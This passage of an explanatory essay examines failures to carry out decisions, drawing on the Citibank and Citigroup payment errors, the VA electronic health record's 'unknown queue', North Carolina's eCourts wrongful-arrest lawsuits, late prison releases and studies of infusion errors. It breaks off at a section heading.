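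In 2021 Furman ruled that the lenders could keep roughly $500 million under a New York rule that sometimes protects creditors who are paid a debt by mistake. The appeals court overturned that judgment in September 2022 because the lenders had notice of the mistake and the loan was not yet due.

### An $81 trillion credit caught after posting

Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, made a larger but harmless error in 2024. Gandel and Franklin (2025) reported it in *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in 'near miss'*, citing an internal account and people familiar with the incident. These sources are weaker evidence than a court's findings, although the bank confirmed the main events.

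In mid-March 2024, a filter for possible sanctions violations blocked four payments totalling $280 to a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon approved their release, but they stayed stuck in its system. The technology team told an employee to enter the payments by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the user had to delete. The employee didn't, and the bank credited the account with $81 trillion. A second employee, whose job was to check the entry, also missed the error.

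A third employee noticed a problem with Citi's account balances 90 minutes after the credit was posted, and the bank reversed the credit several hours later. In *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, Estrada (2025) reports that a spokesperson told her the error was between two of the bank's own ledger accounts and that a payment of that size "could not actually have been executed". The bank did not confirm the amount to her.

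As in the Revlon case, the reviewers missed the error, and it was found in a later check of the balances. Unlike in that case, the money was still inside the bank, so Citigroup could reverse the entry without anyone else's consent.

### Medical orders in the "unknown queue"

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs hospitals for military veterans through its Veterans Health Administration (VHA). On 24 October 2020, the Mann-Grandstaff medical center in Spokane, Washington, became the first of these hospitals to use a new electronic health record made by Cerner, which Oracle bought in 2022. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (VA OIG), investigated what happened to some of the orders doctors entered. The main source is VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events* (2022).

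To order a scan or a follow-up appointment, a doctor had to choose a location from a drop-down list. The software matched each kind of order to the locations that could handle it, but the list showed every location at the hospital. If the doctor chose an unmatched location, the software could not deliver the order. It still accepted the order, gave the doctor the impression that it had gone through, and put it in a holding list called the "unknown queue". The intended clinic did not receive the order, so it had no reason to call the patient.

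Cerner had designed the queue to catch orders that the software could not deliver, so that someone could correct them. But according to the inspectors, the hospital's staff could not see the queue, and VHA could not produce a list of its contents until March 2022. One VHA leader compared the arrangement to a post office that leaves "undeliverable mail behind a bush". A Cerner employee had to send the hospital a daily report, and staff then had to cancel and re-enter each order by hand.

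The confirmation the doctor saw showed only that the records system had accepted the order. As the end-to-end argument implies, only the receiving clinic could have confirmed that the order had arrived. VA's old records system handled the same problem more safely. According to an expert the inspectors consulted, it warned the doctor about an invalid order and did not let the doctor sign it.

Patients were the first to notice the problem, four days after the new system started, when some of them asked about radiology appointments that nobody had scheduled. A technician reported the lost orders to Cerner, and the next day its support staff found more than 2,000 of them. The orders dated from the changeover, when hospital staff had to copy radiology orders from the old system into the new one by hand.

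Cerner finished removing unmatched locations from the list in September 2021, almost a year after the first report, and added a warning for doctors in February 2022. Between October 2020 and June 2021 alone, the software failed to deliver more than 11,000 orders, of which 8,531 were for radiology and 2,512 for other services.

### What happened to the patients

In June 2021, VHA began a clinical review to make sure staff acted on the diverted orders and to find out whether the delays had hurt anyone. The reviewers completed 1,286 assessments and identified 149 adverse events, meaning harm connected with a patient's care.

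| Level of harm | Events | VHA's definition |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 2 | A permanent decrease in the body's functioning, disfigurement, or a need for surgery or inpatient care |
| Moderate | 52 | A longer hospital stay or a higher level of care |
| Minor | 95 | No injury, longer stay or higher level of care |

In one of the two major cases, a psychiatrist saw a homeless veteran who had recently screened positive for suicide risk, and ordered a follow-up appointment in four weeks. The order went to the queue, but nobody scheduled the visit. Six weeks after the first appointment, the veteran called a crisis line from a park with a plan to use a razor. The veteran was taken to a hospital by emergency services and admitted to its mental health unit.

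A moderate case began with an order for a compression stocking fitting. The patient never got the stockings and later needed urgent care for worsening leg swelling. In a minor case, a veteran with uncontrolled diabetes waited 14 months for an appointment with a specialist pharmacist and got it only because the doctor placed a second order.

Diverted orders led to missed and delayed care in these cases, but the cases don't establish how often that happened. The 149 events amount to about 12% of the assessments, but the inspectors do not explain how VHA chose which of the 11,000 orders to assess, so the percentage may not apply to the rest. The inspectors also did not independently verify VHA's data. Almost two-thirds of the events were minor, which under VHA's definition means that no one was injured.

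Clinicians spent more than 400 hours on the first round of the review, and physicians spent almost 56 more on a second look at some of the orders. A hospital leader estimated that local staff then spent 597 hours reviewing and carrying out the orders. A warning at the time of entry might have prevented the gap that required this work.

### "Complete", with 522 orders waiting

On 23 June 2022 the inspectors met VA leaders to discuss their draft report. The executive director of the records programme told them that the work on the unknown queue was complete and that the queue held 28 orders on average. The inspectors had run their own report that morning and found 522 orders across six medical centers.

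The two numbers look like a flat contradiction, but they may both have been right. In a letter two weeks later, VA's deputy secretary, Donald Remy, gave 28 as the average for Mann-Grandstaff alone. The published counts differ widely in what they cover:

| Date | Orders in the queue | Hospitals covered | Who supplied the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 1,221 on average | Mann-Grandstaff | Cerner |
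| May 2022 | 28 on average | Mann-Grandstaff | Cerner |
| 16 May 2022 | 206 | VHA sites | Inspectors |
| 23 June 2022 | 5 | Mann-Grandstaff | A VHA leader |
| 23 June 2022 | 522 | Six medical centers | Inspectors |

Mann-Grandstaff had evidently brought its own queue under control. The assurance that the work was complete was still wrong for the programme as a whole, because other hospitals had since adopted the system and hundreds of orders were waiting there. The inspectors found this by querying the system directly instead of relying on a status report, which is read-back on the scale of an institution. Their count doesn't show how long each order had been waiting, though, and an order that arrived an hour ago is far less worrying than one from March.

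### The deputy secretary's objections

Remy accepted both of the inspectors' recommendations, which were to review why Cerner had not told VA about the queue and to evaluate the queue and the measures against it. But he disputed several points in the draft, which he said contained "material errors or omissions".

He first objected to calling the queue a malfunction. He saw it as a failsafe that caught erroneous orders for correction, and said that unfilled orders were usually the result of human error, such as a data entry mistake. When a VHA leader asked hospital leaders in the Pacific Northwest about eliminating the queue, they emphatically opposed it. The inspectors agreed that the queue worked as designed and removed the word "dysfunction" from the final version. But they did not accept that the doctors were to blame, because the software offered invalid choices and accepted them without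 warning. The inspectors have the better argument on this point, since a failsafe that notifies nobody leaves doctors unaware of mistakes they could have fixed in seconds.

Remy also wanted to exclude the radiology orders, which made up 77% of the total. He said doctors had created them by mistake for walk-in patients, so only the other 2,512 orders were truly unfilled. The inspectors replied that staff had to deal with every order to make sure patients got appropriate care. Most of the radiology orders were for X-rays, which hospitals often do without an appointment, so many of these patients may well have had their X-rays anyway. But Remy's explanation can't account for all of the radiology orders, because the problem was first discovered when patients asked about radiology services that nobody had scheduled. The count of 11,000 undelivered orders is therefore sound, but it is a poor guide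 to how many patients missed care.

Another dispute concerned what VA had known. Remy cited minutes from January 2020 and a workshop later that year as evidence that Cerner and VA had discussed the queue before the launch. Cerner's documents stated that a VA leader had approved it by email, but VA's programme leaders could not provide the email when the inspectors asked for it. The leader and that person's supervisor both told the inspectors that they had not known of the queue. A Cerner vice president, whom the company had named as its expert on the subject, knew of no one who had informed VA's programme office.

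Finally, Remy asked for a comparison with unfilled orders in the old system. The inspectors rejected the request, saying that the old system did not send signed but invalid orders to a queue. That answers the question for this mechanism, but without a baseline it does not show whether the new system lost more orders overall, since the old one may have lost them in other ways.

Remy's letter referred to events that "may have resulted" in harm but did not acknowledge that the queue had harmed patients. In April 2022 the programme's executive director had told Congress there was no evidence that the system had harmed any patients. VHA staff had sent the director details of such harm four months earlier.

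### After the report

Later events supported the inspectors' doubts that the problem was solved. In *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*, Case (2022) told Congress that hundreds of orders were still in the queue in July, and that Oracle Cerner's leaders had confirmed that more software updates were needed. Oracle reported a fix on 1 August. Nearly two months later, VA's health chief, Shereef Elnahal, was "not confident" that the department had fully solved the problem, according to Federal News Network's *VA extends EHR delay to June 2023*. By October, Remy himself was saying publicly that the new system was not delivering for veterans or their doctors. VA wrote to 41,500 veterans whose care the system might have affected, as reported in The Spokesman-Review's *VA postpones rollout of computer system tested in Spokane until mid-2023*. That number covers many kinds of delay,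 including in medications and test results, not just those caused by the queue.

According to the web page for VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue Caused Multiple Events*, the office closed the recommendation about Cerner's failure to inform VA as "not implemented" in September 2022 and the one about the queue itself as implemented in February 2023. An auditor who saw only that both were closed would not know that one had been closed without being implemented.

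VA resumed the rollout in 2026 after largely pausing it for years, with a second wave that year in Ohio and Kentucky (Olsen, 2026, *VA deploys Oracle EHR to 4 medical centers in Ohio, Kentucky*). In August, a member of Congress asked the department how it would resolve recommendations about the records system that the inspector general had closed as not implemented (Baumgartner, 2026). His letter does not mention the queue. By November, an association of VA physicians and dentists wanted another pause and independent safety reviews (Graham, 2026, *VA physicians' and dentists' association urges pause in new health record system*).

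### The same queue in military hospitals

The US military uses the same Cerner product, under the name MHS GENESIS. After the VA report, the Pentagon's inspector general (DoD OIG) checked whether military patients had missed care in the same way. Its *Audit of the DoD's Controls over the Processing of Patient Orders* (2025) counted 347,918 scheduling requests that went to the military's unknown queue between January 2021 and December 2023.

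The conditions that caused trouble at VA were also present here. The software accepted orders with missing or mismatched locations and did not alert the clinicians. Staff at the two hospitals the auditors visited did not know the queue existed. The Defense Health Agency, which runs military hospitals, had created a report listing the queue's contents but did not require anyone to read it, because its chief health informatics officer did not believe the diverted requests affected care.

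To test that belief, the auditors drew a random sample of 110 of the 2,676 requests from the two hospitals and checked each patient's record for evidence of the care the clinician had ordered. In 93 cases the patient had received it. In 13 the patient or the staff had cancelled it, for example because the patient was not eligible for the treatment or had not scheduled the appointment. The remaining four patients had gone to providers outside the military system, and the auditors could not verify whether they received care. The auditors found no case of a diverted request leading to missed care.

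Clinicians explained that the order stayed in the patient's chart and only the scheduling request, a separate message asking administrative staff to arrange the appointment, went to the queue. The auditors confirmed that the order was still in the chart for all 110 requests. Losing a request therefore did not necessarily prevent the care, because a doctor who opened the chart could see what the patient needed, and a patient who called about an appointment could still get one.

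This is good evidence that a diverted request often does no lasting harm, and it usefully corrects the VA report. But it doesn't show that the queue was safe. The auditors looked for evidence that care took place and did not report how long patients had waited, so the VA patient who got a diabetes appointment after 14 months might also have been counted as having received care. They also did not explain why some patients had failed to schedule their appointments. That group could include patients whom nobody called because their requests were in the queue.

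Even if none of the 106 randomly chosen requests led to missed care, the true rate at the two hospitals could still be almost 3%, or about 75 of their 2,676 requests, at the usual 95% confidence level. The result can't be extended to the other hospitals, because the auditors picked one site on the Defense Health Agency's recommendation and the other because it was near Washington. They declined to project their results even to the two sites, because the agency could not confirm that the list of requests was complete or accurate.

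They still recommended that the agency check the queue at least every quarter and warn clinicians before a faulty request goes there. In an earlier job in Texas, the informatics officer had used the queue's report to trace a group of diverted heart-related orders to a missing location. Adding a default location then solved the problem for that type of order.

The agency agreed to retrain staff to use the report and to look into a warning. But it would not let the warning stop a clinician from signing an order, because it wanted patients to get their tests on time. That concern is reasonable because an order that the software blocks may never be entered again. The old VA system blocked invalid orders and so carried that risk. A warning that identifies the problem and lets the clinician correct the location immediately would avoid most of the conflict, and the auditors asked for something close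 to that. The auditors left both recommendations unresolved.

### How failures come to be investigated

Investigators can explain how a gap arose better than almost anyone else, because they can combine records from several organisations and question the people involved. No log at Citibank recorded that three employees had misunderstood a manual, but Furman could establish this because the case went to trial and he heard evidence about what they had believed. The VA inspectors learned from interviews that a question from patients had led to the discovery of the queue.

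An investigation usually starts from a known failure, and its records leave out the cases that went well. Furman's findings don't show how many similar loan transactions Citibank's staff had processed correctly. The VA inspectors counted 11,000 undelivered orders but not the orders that arrived, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their report. Failure rates have to come from studies of routine work, such as those that count errors in giving medicines.

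Chance and severity also determine which failures become public. The Revlon payment went to trial because the sum was enormous and some recipients kept it. If every lender had returned the money, no court would have made findings of fact. Gandel and Franklin report that Citigroup had 13 near misses of $1 billion or more in 2023 and 10 in 2024. A near miss is a wrong amount that the bank processes but recovers. US banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so there is no comprehensive public count. The VA inspectors chose to examine the unknown queue because VHA had ranked it among the three most dangerous of 60 safety concerns.

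Published investigations are therefore likely to overstate how much harm a typical gap causes. For example, VHA's own reviewers found 149 adverse events when they examined the queue at a hospital with known safety problems, while the Pentagon's auditors, who sampled at random from two hospitals, found no missed care in the cases they could verify. Differences in what the reviewers counted and how the hospitals worked may explain some of the contrast, but the choice of cases probably matters too.

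Relying on investigated cases can also make gaps look rarer than they are, because small gaps seldom lead to an investigation. Inspectors examined the unknown queue only after thousands of orders had gone into it, and the $280 stuck at Citigroup became news only because an employee trying to release it left 15 zeros in the amount field.

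## Court and appeal records of restrictions that outlast the decision to lift them

Citigroup's filter blocked the $280 in payments automatically, but releasing them took further steps after the bank approved it, and one of those steps failed. Many restrictions similarly stay in force until a person or a program acts to lift them. If that action fails, someone can stay in jail, or be sent back, after a judge has decided otherwise. Some of these people sue, and their court files are among the few public records of such failures.

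### Lifting by message and expiry by date

In the account-freeze example, the ledger removes the block only on instruction. If that instruction is lost, the ledger raises no error because the block still appears valid, so the customer may not discover the problem until a shop declines the card.

The bank could instead give every freeze an expiry date. Suppose the freeze placed on Monday 2 March ends automatically on Thursday 12 March unless a reviewer renews it. If the release approved on Friday 6 March gets lost, the customer waits at most six more days. That is still too late for the rent due on Monday 9 March, but much better than waiting until someone notices the mistake.

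The drawback is that a renewal can get lost too. Suppose the bank freezes 1,000 accounts, and one instruction in 100 goes missing. Reviewers clear 900 of the accounts within ten days, and the other 100 belong to fraudsters whom the bank investigates for 100 days.

- If lifting needs a message, 9 of the 900 cleared customers stay frozen indefinitely. All 100 fraudsters' accounts stay frozen, as intended.
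- If each freeze lasts ten days, the 9 customers regain their accounts by day ten. But each fraudster's freeze needs nine renewals, and the chance that all nine arrive is 0.99⁹ ≈ 0.914. About 9 of the 100 accounts therefore reopen during the investigation.

With a 50-day term, each of the longer freezes needs only one renewal and about one account reopens early, but an innocent customer could wait 50 days to regain access. A shorter term reduces the risk to people under restriction but increases it for the people the restriction protects.

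A customer whose account stays frozen by mistake will call the bank when they can't pay the rent, but a fraudster whose account reopens early has every reason to keep quiet. A bank that judged the designs by counting complaints would therefore underestimate the harm from restrictions that expire automatically.

### When the restriction protects someone

A lapse does the most harm when the person it affects doesn't know about it. If a restraining order expires because a renewal got lost, a police officer who checks the database will find no order, and the protected person may learn of the lapse only when the other party turns up. Continuing a restriction by default is therefore easier to defend for a restraining order than for a freeze on a bank account.

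A lawsuit over North Carolina's court software includes the case of Robert Lewis, a live-in caretaker. According to the *Second Amended Complaint* (Gupta, Rubert-Schewel and colleagues, 2024), a court issued a restraining order against Lewis in 2016 and soon dissolved it, but the order was still visible in the state's warrant database in 2022. Officers who were called to an argument between Lewis and a neighbour arrested him for violating the order. He spent two days in jail and then, fearing another arrest, looked after his elderly client remotely for several months.

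One compromise is to set a review date, when the system alerts a named person but keeps the restriction in force until that person decides. This avoids accidental lapses and makes restrictions harder to forget, as long as someone reads the alerts.

### North Carolina's two court systems

In June 2019 North Carolina's courts office signed a $100 million contract with Tyler Technologies, a Texas software company, for a package called eCourts. One part, eWarrants, is a database where police officers look up arrest warrants, release orders and bonds. It went into use statewide in July 2022. The other part, Odyssey, holds court case files. It started in Wake County and three other pilot counties in February 2023 and reached Mecklenburg County, which includes Charlotte, that October.

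A judge's decision to dismiss a case therefore went into Odyssey, while an officer at the roadside checked eWarrants. When a case was closed in Odyssey, the software was supposed to clear the warrant in eWarrants.

The plaintiffs allege that Odyssey sometimes did not pass dismissals on to eWarrants. In March 2023, a Wake County court dismissed the charges against Timia Chaplin, along with a warrant for missing an earlier hearing. Odyssey listed the case as "resolved" but, according to the complaint, did not notify eWarrants. An officer arrested Chaplin on the same warrant in April. About a week later, during a traffic stop, she asked another officer to check, and the warrant was still active.

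Correcting the record by hand didn't always work either. Kevin Spruill had already posted bond when a police officer stopped and handcuffed him on 4 March 2023. He showed his release papers, and the officer asked the sheriff's office to update the system, but someone still had to act on that request. Four days later, when Spruill came to court for his hearing, a deputy arrested him on the same warrant.

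Another plaintiff, Rotesha McNeil, told the deputy who stopped her in May 2023 that her case was over. The deputy rightly checked with the sheriff's office in the county that had issued the warrant. An employee there said it was valid, although the court had struck it more than eight months earlier. McNeil was detained for about five hours. Such a check helps only if the record consulted reflects the court's decision. The employee presumably consulted eWarrants, where the same error that led to the stop would have appeared.

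### The figure of 66 people in Mecklenburg County

In Mecklenburg the main complaint was late release from jail. On 17 October 2023 the county's chief district judge, Elizabeth Trosch, sent an email about a "known integration issue" between the two systems. She explained that the defect caused "a discrepancy between the conditions of release documented in eWarrants and Odyssey", according to The Assembly, a North Carolina magazine. If a judge replaced a cash bond with a promise to pay, for example, one system could show the new terms while the other still showed the old ones. Jail staff who relied on the old terms would keep the person locked up until someone paid.

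Since 13 October, four days after the launch, Tyler had been sending the courts office a daily list of failed updates, which clerks and magistrates then corrected by hand. Because this reconciliation was daily, a release that failed just after one list came out might not be listed for almost a day.

The plaintiffs put the number of people held "well beyond" the point at which they had met their release conditions at approximately 66 in the first four days. They say that release used to take two to four hours and that some people now waited two to three days. Three of them give their own times:

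| Plaintiff | Entitled to release | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sarah Fields | 9 October 2023, by court order | 25.5 hours |
| Sayeline Nunez | 10 October 2023, by court order | 26.5 hours |
| Thomas Hayward | 4 December 2023, after posting bond | 14.5 hours |

The judge's email is good evidence that the defect existed, because she was describing a problem that her own staff had to correct. The figure of 66 is weaker evidence, because the plaintiffs don't explain who counted these people or how long a delay had to be to qualify. They also don't give the total number of people released in those four days, so the figure can't be turned into a failure rate.

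The Assembly has given two dates for the judge's warning. Its October 2023 report put the warning eight days after the Mecklenburg launch, but a 2025 report put it eight days before, which would mean that the county went ahead despite it. The 2023 report is right, because the court filing dates the email to 17 October and the North Carolina Judicial Branch's *Mecklenburg County eCourts Transition Process and Go-Live Timeline* gives the launch date as 9 October.

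Officials knew of other problems before the launch. WUNC (2023), a public radio station, reported that by 21 April 2023 the courts office had logged 573 software defects in the pilot counties and Tyler had resolved 393 of them. That left 180 open, but the list included minor faults, so the total is a poor measure of wrongful detention. More worryingly, staff met in June to discuss an "Urgent Warrant Resets Correction". According to the complaint, internal emails showed that release orders for 179 warrants had been "inadvertently deleted". The warrants appeared unserved again, so the people named in them could be arrested a second time.

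### Software faults and human errors

The defendants denied the allegations and largely argued that human error had caused many of the problems. Tyler told the court that its system "works as designed" and that the company was merely a vendor (Sawicki, 2025, *Tyler Tech Says NC Digital Court System 'Works As Designed'*). The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the plaintiffs attributed the arrests and delays to both software and human errors.

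The dates in the plaintiffs' own complaint support part of the defence, because a faulty link to Odyssey can't explain an arrest in a county that wasn't yet using it. Officers arrested Lewis in the autumn of 2022, before any county in the state had started using Odyssey. Allen Sifford was arrested in July 2023 in Gaston County, which wasn't one of the four pilot counties. A court had dismissed his case the previous October, but eWarrants still listed the warrant as active, and he spent more than 48 hours in jail. In McNeil's case, the court struck the warrant five months before Odyssey reached Wake County. Either nobody had removed these orders from eWarrants, or eWarrants itself had a fault.

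The next table groups the main cases by likely cause. The middle column gives the plaintiffs' account, and the last column is an inference from the dates and other details they provide.

| Plaintiff | What went wrong | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Chaplin | Odyssey did not pass the dismissal to eWarrants. | Technical |
| Fields, Nunez, Hayward | The link between the systems failed, and the sheriff had not trained his staff well enough. | Both |
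| McNeil | The warrant stayed in eWarrants after the court struck it. | Probably administrative |
| Messiejah Bradley, Yousef Jallal | Odyssey showed a missed hearing where the case had ended in dismissal. | Unclear |
| Dennis Lassiter | A warrant from 2001, resolved long before, came back during the move to eCourts. | Probably technical |

The Mecklenburg sheriff, Garry McFadden, himself attributed the delays to inadequate training, glitches and crashes. The plaintiffs also criticised him for having no backup, such as a paper release order sent back to the jail with the prisoner. With a paper order, jail staff could have learned of the decision without relying on the link. Magistrates returned to paper on one Sunday that October, after both systems went down.

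Elizabeth Curran O'Brien, a lawyer for the state, argued that paper filing had also "provided multiple opportunities for error". Neither side's published figures show how many people North Carolina arrested before 2022 on warrants that were no longer valid, so the case can't show whether eCourts made wrongful arrests more common overall.

Some records also make it hard to work out afterwards what happened. Prosecutors dismissed the charges against Bradley on 20 July 2023, but Odyssey showed that he had missed court that day, and an officer arrested him in September. The day after the arrest, someone updated Odyssey with a dismissal dated 20 July. An auditor who saw only that date might conclude that the police had ignored a dismissal on file for two months. To avoid this, the audit trail has to show when someone entered the dismissal as well as when it took effect.

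In Lassiter's case, a magistrate ticked a box on a form to confirm the warrant "via Electronic Warrants and/or Odyssey". The form doesn't show which system the magistrate checked, although their records could differ. Another plaintiff, Qiana Robertson, missed a hearing because her court date had moved forward by seven weeks without notice to her or her lawyer. The reason listed in Odyssey was "Reset by Court", but according to the complaint, nobody in the clerk's or prosecutor's office could explain the change. Officers arrested her for failing to appear, and she had to pay a $2,000 bond.

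### A ruling on the allegations, then a settlement

In 2025 federal judge William Osteen ruled on the defendants' requests to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides whether they would support a legal claim. Osteen allowed the negligence claim against Tyler to continue because the plaintiffs had "plausibly alleged" that the company owed them a duty of care, breached it and so caused their injuries. Carolina Journal's *Judge allows eCourts lawsuit to proceed against vendor, Mecklenburg sheriff* quotes his warning that his findings on duty were "preliminary and based solely upon the complaint". He repeated the figure of 66 in his order, and some news coverage reports that he noted it, but he had heard no evidence on it.

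Osteen also let three plaintiffs proceed against McFadden over late releases, but he dismissed Wake County Sheriff Willie Rowe from the case because Rowe had statutory immunity for alleged negligence in executing warrants. O'Brien had similarly argued that detention on a warrant that looks valid does not by itself violate the constitution, even if a court had already recalled the warrant.

This makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for an outdated record. An officer who relies on the record has a good defence, so the claim has to be against whoever should have updated it. But the plaintiffs had already dropped the court clerks and the courts office, after a state Supreme Court ruling extended governmental immunity to clerks. The only remaining defendants were the software company and one sheriff.

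The next stage, the exchange of evidence, could have shown how many releases were late and why. But according to Law360's *CHAPLIN et al v. ROWE et al*, a news log of the case, the plaintiffs complained in March 2026 that the defence had produced "virtually nothing" for five months and then hundreds of thousands of documents at the last minute. In May their lawyers told the court that a sheriff's office was delaying the release of its own records.

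By June the plaintiffs and Tyler were close to a settlement. Tyler still maintained that the claims had no merit but said it wanted to avoid the cost and uncertainty of litigation, The Assembly reported. Hewlett (2026) reported in *The eCourts Legal Saga May Be Over* that a September docket entry confirmed a deal, which needed a judge's approval. In late October, Hewlett (2026) reported in *The Company That Built eCourts Will Pay North Carolinians for Problems* that Tyler would create a fund for people who were wrongly arrested or detained, without admitting wrongdoing. Hundreds of people may receive payments.

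Because of the settlement, no trial will decide whether Tyler's software caused the arrests and delays. A payment without an admission is weak evidence of fault, because a company may pay to end a case it expects to win. The claims against McFadden were still pending in June.

An earlier case ended similarly. People detained in Shelby County, Tennessee, sued Tyler and county officials in 2016 over late releases after a switch to Odyssey. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, the court refused to dismiss the claim against Tyler, finding that the company could reasonably have foreseen that negligent installation or design would keep people in jail too long. The case settled for nearly $5 million. The clearest statement about cause comes from officials in Lubbock County, Texas. According to Osteen's order, they "admitted" that the switch to Odyssey had led to longer detention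 than necessary, though they had little to gain from saying so.

### Late releases in Louisiana and Cuyahoga County

A freeze can expire by itself, but a prison must act to release someone whose sentence has ended. The US Justice Department investigated Louisiana's prison system and reported in January 2023 that the state routinely held people past their release dates. More than a quarter of the people it released between January and April 2022 had been held too long. The department also found that the state failed to track late releases.

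The late releases had mainly administrative causes. Courts and sheriffs had to send paperwork to the prison system, whose staff then had to calculate each release date. An expiry date ends a restriction only if the system that enforces it can act on the date automatically. A bank ledger can remove a block at midnight without anyone's help, but a prisoner stays in custody until staff process the release. If nobody tracks late releases, managers also cannot tell whether the process is getting better or worse.

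The Justice Department's findings are stronger evidence than the allegations in the eCourts case, because investigators examined the prison system's records and could compare late releases with all releases. But the findings are still one side's conclusions in a dispute, not a court's judgment.

In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, a court certified a class in March 2026 in a case about people whom the county had not released within 18 hours. Certification lets the court hear many people's claims together but does not decide whether they win. The decision matters because defendants often argue that every late release has its own cause. Law360 reported that Tyler made this argument in January 2024, when it told the North Carolina court that proving negligence would take many individual trials. A fixed time limit makes it easier to define a group, though the reasons for the delays may still differ.

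The number of people counted as held too long also depends on the time limit used. The eCourts plaintiffs proposed to include anyone whom the new software had kept in jail for more than two hours after the reason for detention ended. They said a normal release in Mecklenburg took two to four hours before eCourts, so a count based only on that limit would include many ordinary releases. Under Cuyahoga's 18-hour limit, Fields and Nunez would count but Hayward would not. A case in Marion County, Indiana, used 12 hours, and the plaintiffs alleged that more than 13,400 people had waited longer because the jail's software was incompatible with Odyssey. Totals from different lawsuits can't be compared unless they use the same limit.

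### Failures that never reach a court

A lawsuit can uncover information that an organisation would not publish. The emails about the 179 warrants and the judge's note about the faulty link became public because lawyers put them in a court filing. Plaintiffs can also give exact times for the decision and the release, which help desk complaints rarely include.

But plaintiffs are people who noticed the failure and found a lawyer. Someone who spends six extra hours in a cell may assume jails are slow. Others settle before a case becomes public. A few days after McNeil's arrest, according to the complaint, the Wake County clerk offered her $300 to give up all claims against him, his employees and the state. Anyone who accepted such an offer without suing would not appear in the court files.

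Appeals are even less likely to reveal these failures, because a person whose restriction should already be over has no decision to overturn. In the bank example, a reviewer who opened the customer's case would see "released" and might close the appeal as already resolved.

Repeating a decision may not fix a failure to carry it out, as happened with Christopher Clegg, who was not a plaintiff. On 13 February 2023, the day Odyssey started in Wake County, a court sentenced him to time he had already served, which should have freed him, but the jail kept him. A week later he went back to court and received the same sentence for the same charge. According to the lawsuit, he did not get out until 9 March, more than two weeks after the second sentence.

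A routine comparison of records can find errors that nobody has complained about. In Dallas County's *Final Audit Report District Clerk Registry FY2023*, auditors examined how bond payments entered in one county system reached another, Odyssey. They found 635 receipts for felony bonds that staff or software had posted 10 to 305 business days late, and 52 that had never arrived. Another 175 appeared twice because an employee and an automated link had each posted the same payment. These errors concern money, and the auditors did not examine whether anyone stayed in jail because of them. The duplicates could lead the county to refund the same bond twice, but a person who received an extra refund would be unlikely to sue.

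## Field measurements of how often actions match orders and recommendations

Unlike the investigations and lawsuits, studies of routine work also count the cases that went right. Researchers have done such studies in hospitals, where they compared doctors' orders with the infusions running at the bedside, and in courts, where they compared computed recommendations with judges' bail decisions. A doctor's order is an approval that a nurse has to carry out, so a mismatch usually needs correcting. A risk score only produces a recommendation, which the judge is free to reject, so a mismatch may just mean that the judge disagreed.

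None of these studies involved AI agents. The pumps follow fixed settings and the risk scores add up points, so the rates can't be applied to an agent that chooses its own tool calls. False-success rates for agents come mainly from experiments.

### Checking 2,008 infusions in England

An intravenous infusion delivers a drug or fluid into a vein over minutes or hours. A doctor orders what to give and how fast, and a nurse hangs the bag and usually sets a pump. In *Errors and discrepancies in the administration of intravenous infusions*, Lyons, Furniss and colleagues (2018) compared 2,008 infusions with their orders in 16 English hospital trusts for the ECLIPSE project. In each trust, two trained staff members, usually a nurse and a pharmacist, spent about a day in each clinical area checking the running infusions against the orders and the hospital's policies. They asked ward staff about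 differences they couldn't explain.

The observers rated how likely each deviation was to harm the patient if nobody intervened. Minor or intentional deviations counted as discrepancies and more serious ones as errors. An infusion could have both, so the rows below overlap.

| What the observers found | Infusions | Share of 2,008 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one discrepancy | 1,065 | 53.0% |
| At least one deviation, minor or serious, in giving the drug or fluid itself | 427 | 21.3% |
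| At least one error | 231 | 11.5% |
| A potentially harmful error | 23 | 1.1% |

Most of the difference between 53% and 1.1% comes from problems with labels, wristbands and documentation, which made up 1,219 of the 1,491 separate discrepancies. The most common was tubing without the label that hospital policy required. A patient with unlabelled tubing may still be getting the right drug at the right rate, so most of these discrepancies are not gaps between what was ordered and what the patient received. The second row is a better estimate of such gaps, but it is still slightly too high because it includes expired drugs and 67 cases in which nurses skipped the pump's drug library or chose the wrong entry.

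Even when the infusion itself differed from the order, the difference was often small, such as an antibiotic given half an hour late. The observers judged that none of the 23 potentially harmful errors was likely to prolong a hospital stay or cause lasting harm. In the most serious case, a patient received the antibiotic vancomycin too fast and in half the required amount of fluid, and had pain and red lumps along the arm.

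The discrepancy rate also depends on a hospital's rules, so a hospital could raise its rate by adopting a stricter labelling policy. The rate ranged from 13.5% to 100% across trusts and had no visible relationship to the error rate.

### The American count

*The frequency of intravenous medication administration errors related to smart infusion pumps* (Schnock, Dykes and colleagues, 2017) used a similar method in ten US hospitals, all with smart pumps, which compare the programmed dose with preset limits. Of 1,164 administrations, 60% had at least one error, but just five errors, or 0.4 per 100 administrations, rated as potentially harmful on the English study's scale.

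The US error rate of 60% is about five times the English rate of 11.5%. Lyons and colleagues think this is probably because they separated discrepancies from errors, while the US team counted breaches of hospital policy as errors. The English figure of 53% is therefore a better comparison for the US rate.

Both studies recorded the infusions that were running when the observers arrived. A 24-hour drip is 24 times as likely to be running at that moment as a one-hour antibiotic, so slow infusions are overrepresented. The samples also leave out mistakes that staff had already corrected. Ward managers in England knew about the study, so nurses there may have been more careful than usual. Lyons and colleagues expected little effect, because the observers did not announce their dates and checked infusions rather than watching nurses work. A bigger concern may be that the observers worked at the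 hospitals they were checking and could have overlooked bad habits they shared with the staff.

### Infusions that stopped early or ran too long

One order in England called for a litre of salt solution over 12 hours. The chart gave a start time of 23:25, so an auditor with only the chart would assume the infusion ended at 11:25. At 13:00 the observers found the pump unplugged, its battery empty and about 150 mL still in the bag.

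Another 76 infusions had no valid order. Almost half were fluids for flushing the line, and 20 were repeats of fluids that a doctor had prescribed earlier and not renewed. In the US study, the same category includes infusions still running after someone had discontinued the order, according to Schnock's *Intravenous medication errors related to smart infusion pumps*. Several of the US hospitals later set a time limit, in minutes, for stopping a drug once its order had ended.

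### Comparing the order with two other records

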